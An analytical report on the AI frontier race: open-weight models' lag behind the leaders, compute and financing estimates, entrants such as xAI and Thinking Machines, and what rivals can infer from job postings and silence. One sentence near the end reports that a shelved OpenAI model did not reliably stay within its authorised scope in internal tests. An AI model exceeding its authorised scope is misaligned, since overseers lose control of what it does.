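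Mozilla also calculated that the length of the tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is doubtful because a developer that copies known methods, or trains on a stronger model's outputs, has less left to copy as it gets closer.

Raschka's figures for December 2026 show a smaller gap for the best open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind that day.

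The gap seems wider in cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a version of the ECI that uses cyber benchmarks. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber performance, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human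 expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched a model from seven months earlier. The institute gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios. It also can't tell whether a model that fails the long attack lacks cyber skill or loses track of the plan.

### Do benchmarks flatter the followers?

All these lags could be underestimates if followers' models do better on benchmarks than in real use. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence that developers of open-weight models train harder for benchmark scores. A follower can also see which tests the leaders report and prepare for those. The longer lag on the simulated network attack fits this explanation, since few developers are likely to have trained for it, but long attacks may also be harder.

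Old benchmarks can hide the gap even if nobody trains for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using one fixed set to compare models from different years is a mistake. Once the leading model gets almost everything right, its score has little room to rise, and followers can close the gap in scores while the leader keeps improving at harder work. The ECI reduces this problem by adding new benchmarks and giving more weight to the informative ones, but it still needs enough hard tests to distinguish the best models.

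Cloutier and colleagues also claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that a model only 34 days behind on the ECI, as R1 was, may still be much less useful in practice than the frontier models. They think more highly of recent open-weight models, and say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

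Customers' choices are harder to game than benchmarks, though they also depend on price. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were open-weight. Closed models earned 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. These figures are from different years, so they can't be compared directly, but many customers paid much more for closed models in 2025, which suggests that those models did something for them that cheaper ones could not.

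At the recent rate of progress, each point by which benchmarks overstate a follower's ECI score makes its lag look about 26 days shorter. If the scores of every organisation except Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were two points too high, Moonshot and Alibaba would have been more than six months behind on 1 September 2026, and only the three record-holders would have been within six months. The number within twelve months would have fallen only from ten to nine.

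## What keeps other organisations out: compute, money or people?

Only about ten organisations were within a year of the frontier in September 2026, although many more firms and governments could afford to try. A newcomer needs enough computing power for a large training run and the experiments that come first, and enough money to pay for both until revenue from customers covers the cost. It also needs a few hundred able staff, some of whom have worked on a frontier model before, and owners who want to spend the money this way. Having plenty of one makes up for a lack of another only if the newcomer can trade one for the other.

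### How much compute the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and serving customers, and include rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
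| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, multiplied by a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, multiplied by a partly guessed share |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its known data centres |

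The unit compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). The comparison ignores differences in memory and in how well a team's software keeps the chips busy, so two developers with the same total may get different amounts of useful work from their chips.

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025, allowing for rounding and for a 10 percent chance that the figure includes cooling and other building overheads. It then assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold shortly before, and works out how many chips the power could run. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and reports the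 median and the range that holds 90 percent of the results. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, though, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000.

The Anthropic figure depends on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference.

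The hard part of estimating Google DeepMind's compute is deciding how much of Google's to count. Google owned chips equal to about 5 million H100s, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work and models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall, which gives the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s. It calls its equivalent guess for Meta "vibe-sy". If both DeepMind guesses were 20 percentage points too high, the estimate would drop to about 0.9 million, and DeepMind would fall below Anthropic.

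The order of the top four is therefore uncertain, except that Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI. The estimates of scale are much more reliable, and all five probably had more than half a million H100-equivalents, over a hundred times as many as the invented firm Larkfield. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years, so a newcomer that plans to reach OpenAI's current capacity in 2028 will be far too small.

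### What it costs, and why cash isn't enough

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A newcomer wouldn't have to match all of that, because some of it pays for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Matching that effort would cost roughly $12 billion a year at Anthropic's prices.

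A newcomer in a hurry would pay more for compute. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded those bookings, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. She also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, so anyone who orders chips today faces a long wait. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying the industry enough compute to meet demand.

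Anthropic doesn't seem short of money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. It also got others to pay for much of its equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion was for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

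Suppliers made much of this financing possible. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centre rents. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected part. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

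That conclusion is reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not for a newcomer. Anthropic's lenders could see that it had a leading model and that its sales were growing very fast, and its suppliers expected to sell it many more chips. A start-up without a leading model or fast-growing sales would have to rely on investors willing to lose all the money they put in, or on a rich parent company.

Even a rich parent company can't buy everything quickly. Epoch AI points out that a data centre site with a large power connection, permits and builders at work is worth far more than an empty field. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack used sites from several developers so that work could proceed at all of them at once. A government with $50 billion and no such sites would have to wait for them or outbid someone who already has a contract.

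### Who has the rest of the chips?

The five leading developers probably used less than half of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, though perhaps not much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by then at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of that. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share would be 51 percent, but slower installation would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which would reduce the share.

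The other 10 million or so chips would in theory be enough for sixteen more developers the size of xAI. Many of them run recommendation systems, image generators, robots, biology models and the language models of smaller developers. Whether these chips could be used to build a frontier model depends on who owns them.

Google and Meta have the most freedom to reassign their chips, but both already build large models. At the end of 2025, Meta was probably using about 800,000 H100-equivalents to choose which posts and advertisements to show. It could give some of them to its researchers, but they support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year.

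Microsoft and Amazon own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and have promised them to those customers. Amazon's campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Such contracts don't rule out entry. Amazon also has chips that it doesn't rent out, and its Ergo model got within six months of the frontier. Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave have plenty of chips, but they have no team to train a leading model and would have to turn away paying customers to free up chips for training.

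Chinese chip owners have the teams to build frontier AI, but American export controls restrict their access to chips. Smuggling helps them a little. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. If each H100-equivalent cost $30,000, that would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of what OpenAI was using.

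For most owners of compute, the biggest obstacle to training a frontier model is probably the rent they would give up. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. An owner who trains a model on such chips has to believe that the model will earn more than Anthropic would pay for them. xAI had a team and a nearly competitive model, and still chose to rent out a large part of its capacity. If other owners reason the same way, they will tend to rent their compute to the leading companies.

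In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute. If theirs grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share doubles in two and a half years. Everyone else's compute would still grow more than elevenfold in that time, but the ratio of their compute to the two leaders' would fall from four to about one and a half. This ratio matters because the compute a newcomer needs depends on how much the leaders have.

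### Can a developer keep up with a tenth of the compute?

A newcomer could also try to get by with less compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for the shortfall by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developers more than the leaders, because if both become three times as efficient, the leaders still have a tenfold advantage.

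Epoch AI expects developers with more compute to invent faster, if anything. Most of the compute that developers use for research goes on experiments, so those with less can test fewer ideas. Some inventions also save more compute in larger models. The leaders can pay more too, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. There is still a decent case that scarcity encourages invention. DeepSeek came up with a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a method of reinforcement learning that takes less compute, and a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

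Copying a system costs less than inventing it, because someone else has already tried the approaches that failed. In Epoch AI's best example, a small academic team built a close imitation of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with limited information about how it worked. The imitation used about half the compute but scored 80 on the main measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Other developers also copied reasoning models within months.

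But the leaders can copy too, and open-weight developers make it easy for them. An organisation that copies also needs perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader keeps improving. And copying doesn't seem to have replaced research, because MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) is more promising because it mostly helps whoever is behind. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil its own R1 model into smaller ones.

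Those smaller models kept much of R1's ability, but the smallest did far worse on hard problems. R1 used 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. On MATH, an easier set of problems, even the smallest model got 83.9 percent, compared with R1's 97.3. Judging by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the smallest model kept.

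There is little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat similar models while using about a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one part of its training method. People preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the smaller model does noticeably worse on some tests. From such examples, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also can't replace all of reinforcement learning, because some of a model's training has to come from attempting tasks and learning from its own mistakes.

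Distillation also depends on access to the leaders' models. A developer can keep its best model private or sell it only to chosen customers, though it gives up some revenue by doing so. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, and that investors don't know how much of its income comes from customers who use Claude for it.

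Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but says its evidence is limited. The lags reported earlier allow a rough check. MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent in 2025, so suppose each had a twentieth of Anthropic's compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, that shortage alone would put them about 13 months behind. Zhipu's best model was 6.9 months behind when it came out and MiniMax's was 9.8, so they seem to have reduced the twentyfold disadvantage by factors of about four and two respectively. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion quite well, but the assumptions are loose enough that it could be a coincidence. If benchmarks overstate how good these companies' models are, they have made up less of the gap.

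The best counterevidence is DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, yet it was only 34 days behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One could argue that a good enough team can get this close with a tenth of the compute. The timing also helped, because reasoning was a new and unusually large improvement that did not yet take much compute to exploit. DeepSeek's best model of August 2026 was 6.2 months behind at release. A similar breakthrough could let another small developer catch up for a while, but R1 is weak evidence that the developer could then keep up.

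Money also makes it harder to stay at the frontier. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined sales running at $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI. Leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, so their lead in capability may grow even if the ratio of their compute to their rivals' stays the same.

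### What happened to those who tried

Entrants to the field have been short of different things, so comparing them provides a very rough natural experiment. It is very rough because the entrants also differed in many other ways and each chose its own strategy.

xAI had money and chips. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with a small team that included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 came within a point of the record. So a rich founder could go from nothing to nearly the frontier in a little over two years. What it lacked was efficiency, since by Epoch AI's estimates Grok 3 took over a hundred times as much training compute as the similarly capable DeepSeek-R1. By September 2026 xAI was almost seven months behind, and Anthropic was renting its first big data centre. It hasn't given up, since it plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents,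 but its chips didn't keep it near the front.

Meta had money, chips and years of experience, but decided that it lacked the right people. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 had come close to the record. A year later Meta was nearly twelve months behind, so in the middle of 2025 it spent billions of dollars on new researchers and leaders. By September 2026, after the release of its new Muse models, it was less than seven months behind. This recovery was much faster than building a team from scratch. But Meta also moved compute from its core business to frontier AI during the same period, so we can't tell how much the hiring helped. The earlier decline is at least as informative, because Meta fell behind despite having some of the world's largest clusters.

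Several senior researchers have left large companies to start laboratories with plenty of expertise but much less compute than those companies.

| Laboratory | What it had | What was scarce | Result by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist | Compute, staff and revenue, since it planned no early products | No model within a year of the frontier |
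| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and John Schulman, both former OpenAI leaders | Compute, and perhaps staff it could keep | A model 9.2 months behind at release |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Compute, and staff from the three leading developers | No model within a year of the frontier |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind | Compute and time | No model within a year of the frontier |

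A benchmark for language models may never measure what LeCun, Silver and Sutskever achieve, so their blank results don't count as failures. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end and is working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Silver wants systems that learn from their own experience. Sutskever said at the start that his company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

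Thinking Machines is the fairest test, and it did respectably. It got within a year of the frontier, but no closer than several Chinese developers that hired few people from American companies. It may also have fewer experienced people than its reputation suggests. In an AI-written forecast that needs independent checking, FutureSearch could confirm only five to nine people there who had held senior positions at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. FutureSearch expects new laboratories to grow slowly because the leading developers pay people to stay, and because contracts can stop those who leave from working for a rival for 6 to 12 months.

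Money is also tight by frontier standards. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, according to press reports. That would cover less than a month of Anthropic's compute spending in late 2026.

These cases suggest that an organisation can get within six to ten months of the leaders in different ways. xAI and Meta did it with large clusters, DeepSeek and Moonshot with good methods and far fewer chips, and Thinking Machines with a handful of veterans. All three record-holders probably had around a million H100-equivalents or more by the end of 2025, but Meta had about as many and wasn't close to leading. Compute on that scale therefore looks necessary for leading but isn't enough.

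### A bomb on paper

An experiment begun in 1964 separated skill from materials more cleanly than any company has. The American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired two young physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons work to test whether a country without nuclear weapons (an "Nth country") could design one from public information. One left during the project and another replaced him.

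The *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), edited by W. J. Frank and later declassified with much of the text removed, describes the rules. The physicists could use only unclassified sources. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. After about three person-years, they had a design that the laboratory evidently considered credible.

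The participants in the experiment never had to obtain plutonium, build anything or test it. For a real country, those steps would have been most of the cost and much of the delay, and the easiest part for others to detect. The experiment showed that keeping the design secret gave little protection against a few capable people, so controlling the materials mattered more.

Chips have a similar role in AI, but the comparison understates how much skill AI needs. The physicists were given their experimental results, while AI developers have to run their own experiments, which use most of their research compute. The physicists also had to convince a panel of experts only once, on paper, but an AI model has to work in practice. In AI, a shortage of chips also causes a shortage of skilled people, because nobody can practise running a big cluster without access to one.

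### How many could meet every condition?

The conditions allow a rough estimate of how many organisations could compete for the record within two years. Renting 600,000 H100-equivalents (about what xAI had) for two years would cost around $14 billion at the prices Epoch AI assumes for long contracts in 2025. A newcomer would probably pay more, and would also need staff and data, so the estimate starts with organisations that could raise $25 billion. There are perhaps 150 such firms and governments. That number is a guess, as are all the shares below.

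| Condition | Share of all 150 that meet it | Left if shares are multiplied | Share of those still in that meet it | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could find $25 billion over two years | All | 150 | All | 150 |
| Could have 600,000 H100-equivalents running within two years | 16% | 24 | 16% | 24 |
| Could recruit a few hundred technical staff, including dozens with frontier experience | 20% | 5 | 67% | 16 |
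| Would commit the money to this | 16% | 0.8 | 63% | 10 |

Multiplying the shares gives fewer than one organisation, which is wrong because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX would all pass. The error comes from treating the conditions as unrelated. A typical oil company or European government would struggle to recruit experienced researchers, so the share for all 150 is low. But an organisation that can get 600,000 H100-equivalents is much more likely to be able to recruit them, since it has money for salaries and researchers want to work where the chips are. It is also more likely to be willing to build frontier AI, because few organisations arrange that much compute without a plan for it. The last two columns account for this by applying each condition only to the organisations that passed the previous one.

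That gives about ten organisations, six of which already build large models. The other four might include Microsoft, which has money and chips but was far behind in September 2026, and perhaps a Gulf state. Lower guesses could leave only the six. If 40 of the 150 could get the chips, 30 of those could also hire the staff, and two-thirds of those 30 were willing, there would be 20.

Moonshot and DeepSeek probably have too little compute to pass the test, though DeepSeek's history shows that a team can get close to the frontier without meeting that condition. Meta meets every condition but was still more than six months behind the frontier in September 2026. The estimate of ten therefore counts organisations that could make a serious attempt to lead, including some that would fail.

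## Can an organisation tell what its rivals are working on?

Perhaps ten organisations could make a serious attempt to lead within two years. A developer that wants to know what they are doing has to find out whether a given rival exists, whether it is working on the same problem, and how far it has got. Strong evidence on one of these questions can be useless for answering the others.

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented firm with 4,000 H100-equivalents, has found a promising way for a model to keep learning after its release. Larkfield can easily list the companies with enough chips and staff to compete. It doesn't know whether any of them has had the same idea, or whether one that has is still at the stage of a page of notes or already has a working system. A government that fears a secret foreign project may find it harder to establish whether the project exists than what it is working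 on or how far it has got.

### What each signal can show

| Signal | Does a rival exist? | Is it working on the same problem? | How far has it got? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Yes, if it recruits openly | Good for new products and hardware, poor for research ideas | Very little |
| Publications | Yes, with names and employers | Good, but often late and limited to what the employer allows | A minimum, as of the date of the work |
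| Hiring of known specialists | Yes, if they update their profiles | A hint, from what they did before | Little, since the work may only be starting |
| Chip purchases and data centres | Good for large projects | Almost nothing | A rough upper limit on the size of training runs |
| Behaviour of released products | Yes | Shows abilities, seldom the method | A minimum, as of the release date |
| Leaks and rumours | Sometimes the only sign | Sometimes very specific | Often out of date or exaggerated |

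Large data centres are the hardest of these signals to hide. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, then estimates their power and computing capacity from images, permits and company statements. Its database launched with 13 American sites and later covered 99. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the original 13 held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15 percent of the world's AI compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

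The method also works across borders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. But a picture of a building doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Even for Google, which publishes accounts and answers analysts' questions, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the compute went to DeepMind.

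Purchases are a weaker signal when the buyer has a reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. It estimates the true number at 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Two alleged schemes account for almost 90 percent of the documented total, which would have been about 30,000 if investigators had missed both. Because many of the chips pass through dozens of resellers, knowing about a shipment isn't enough to tell which developer ended up with it.

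Hiring can show that a company is changing direction without showing what it plans to do. When Meta spent billions of dollars on researchers in 2025, rivals could see that it was trying to catch up, but the names of the new staff didn't show what they would try. A list of new hires is also weak evidence of progress, because a company often hires specialists when a project is in trouble.

Released models show what a rival could do on the day of release, and even that can come as a surprise. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recalls in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most people had expected, including staff at American AI companies. DeepSeek had been publishing technical papers for about a year by then, so secrecy can't have been the main reason for the surprise. CSET's *Wuhan's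 AI Development* concluded from this episode that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's AI progress.

Leaks can be more specific than any public signal. Buck often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him what sound like important commercial secrets. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Staff also take information with them when they change employers, which is probably a bigger leak. But companies keep some projects from most of their own employees, so a source may know only part of what a company is working on. Buck guesses that an ordinary technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

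### What Epoch AI learned from job postings

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. The study is a good test of how much job postings reveal because it covers both products and research.

The clearest clues were about devices. OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer hardware project. One was for an engineer to build the imaging system of a portable, battery-powered product, another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device, and the listing for a third mentioned custom chips. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was developing something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Two hardware and operations jobs in Singapore suggested it was moving towards manufacturing. Google DeepMind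 was recruiting two people to work on smart glasses and nine for a robotics programme, apparently to build a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

OpenAI had 21 open roles connected with designing its own chips, and Anthropic had none. Anthropic was looking for people to oversee data centres that outside partners would design and build, and for three lawyers to negotiate data centre contracts. The lack of chip roles at Anthropic is fairly good evidence that it had no large chip project of its own at the time, because such a project needs many specialists whom an AI company doesn't usually employ. It is weak evidence against a small team drawn from existing staff, or a design made by a supplier.

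The postings were vaguer about training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds environments and deals with outside suppliers, and another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to work on training with simulators, artificial feedback and self-play, in which a model learns by competing or cooperating with copies of itself. A competitor could conclude that both companies were working on environments, which it had probably guessed already. It could not learn which tasks the environments contained or how much they improved a model.

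Denain and Hutcheson caution that a posting describes a job a company wants to fill, so 20 open roles could belong to a large, growing team or to one that doesn't exist yet. One advert may lead to ten hires or none. They find postings most informative about entirely new products, because with existing products outsiders often can't tell whether a new engineer will extend an old feature or build something new.

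Research ideas are even harder to detect from job postings, because few postings are for research. Research made up 12 percent of postings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, compared with 31 and 28 percent for sales and related work. OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3 percent of its openings, which implies about 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. An employer also has no reason to advertise a job if three of its existing researchers are testing a new training method.

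### How far ahead are the models that outsiders can't use?

OpenAI has held back some of its best models for months. According to Buck, it finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. He also says it kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when an early version known as Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. Rumours about Q* reached the press that November, so rivals could know that OpenAI had a project that seemed to involve mathematics, but they had little idea how well it worked.

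Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in 2025 that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He made the guess in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which had been in draft for a year, so the guess may partly describe 2024. Buck thinks the gap has since shrunk, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. He estimates that he would now learn about as much from working inside an AI company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median estimate among the company staff he asked was similar. But he was thinking of information that helps make AI safe, and he already hears a lot from insiders, so a competitor looking for training methods might find inside information much more valuable.

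These figures measure different gaps. The GPT-4 figure runs from the end of pretraining to release, and the o1 figure from an early research result to release. Kokotajlo's figure runs from the first appearance of a capability to its announcement, whether or not outsiders can use the model. The difference became important in 2026, when companies announced capabilities without releasing the models that had them.

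Buck notes that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after starting to use it internally, although it had no plans at the time to release the model. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web, on 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model, which it had still not released. Rivals could judge from the proofs how good the model was at mathematics, but not how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI cautioned that proofs not checked by computer could contain errors. It also hasn't made clear when the model first had this ability, so the case neither confirms nor refutes a gap of three to nine months.

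Sometimes a company never releases a model it has developed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The 2026 cases therefore fit Buck's view better for announcements than for releases. They are also a biased sample, because they include only capabilities that somebody has revealed. Outsiders cannot include in the average a capability that a company has hidden for a year and is still hiding.

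Even a gap at the short end of Kokotajlo's range would affect comparisons between companies. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three to nine months of progress amounts to 3.5 to 10.5 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5. If both developers hold their models back for equally long, the measured distance between them is still about right, but if one waits seven months and the other waits one, it may be badly wrong.

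Buck expects the gap to widen again if one company gets well ahead, because that company would be under less pressure to release its best models. He adds that finished applications, such as research assistants and coding agents, reveal less about the underlying model than direct access does. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers a similar possibility for China, in which a very capable model stays inside laboratories and ministries and everyone else hears only rumours.

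### How much does silence tell?

Larkfield thinks there is an even chance that a particular rival is pursuing its idea. It reads the rival's papers, job adverts and product announcements for six months and finds no sign of it. A rival that wasn't pursuing the idea would certainly show no sign. Suppose that 80 percent of rivals that were pursuing it would show none either, because the work needs few people and companies rarely publish their training methods. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

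odds after = odds before × (chance of silence if active ÷ chance of silence if inactive)

The odds were 1 to 1 before, so they are now 1 × (0.8 ÷ 1), or 0.8 to 1, which is a probability of 44 percent. Six months of careful watching lowered the probability by only 6 percentage points. If Larkfield had started at 20 percent, it would have ended at 17 percent.

Silence would be much stronger evidence if active rivals were bad at keeping secrets. If only 10 percent of them could hide all signs of their work, the same search would cut the probability from 50 to 9 percent. So before concluding anything from silence, Larkfield needs to ask how likely it would be to notice a rival working on the idea.

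Watching for longer may not help. Suppose Larkfield starts by putting the probability that a rival is active at 50 percent. If it had an independent 20 percent chance of spotting an active rival every six months, five such periods without a sign would reduce that probability to 25 percent. But if 80 percent of active rivals never reveal anything, because their projects are small and their staff discreet, the probability would not fall below 44 percent however long Larkfield watched.

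Silence from many rivals is also only weak evidence that none of them is pursuing the idea. If ten rivals each have an independent 20 percent chance of pursuing it, the chance that at least one is doing so is 89 percent. If all ten show no sign of it, that chance falls to 84 percent.

The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, but something similar has happened. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew them, so anyone at DeepMind who had assumed from the two companies' silence that neither knew would have been wrong.

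An organisation can also overestimate what its rivals know. Buck has heard that when OpenAI was secretly using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step, it wrongly assumed that other companies knew about the method. This is second-hand, but it suggests that even a leading developer with plenty of industry contacts can make this mistake.

### Three guesses from the nuclear age

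Silence can also be evidence that a rival is working on something, if starting a project would make it stop publishing. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched American journals for responses to a discovery about uranium fission he had helped make two years earlier. He found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

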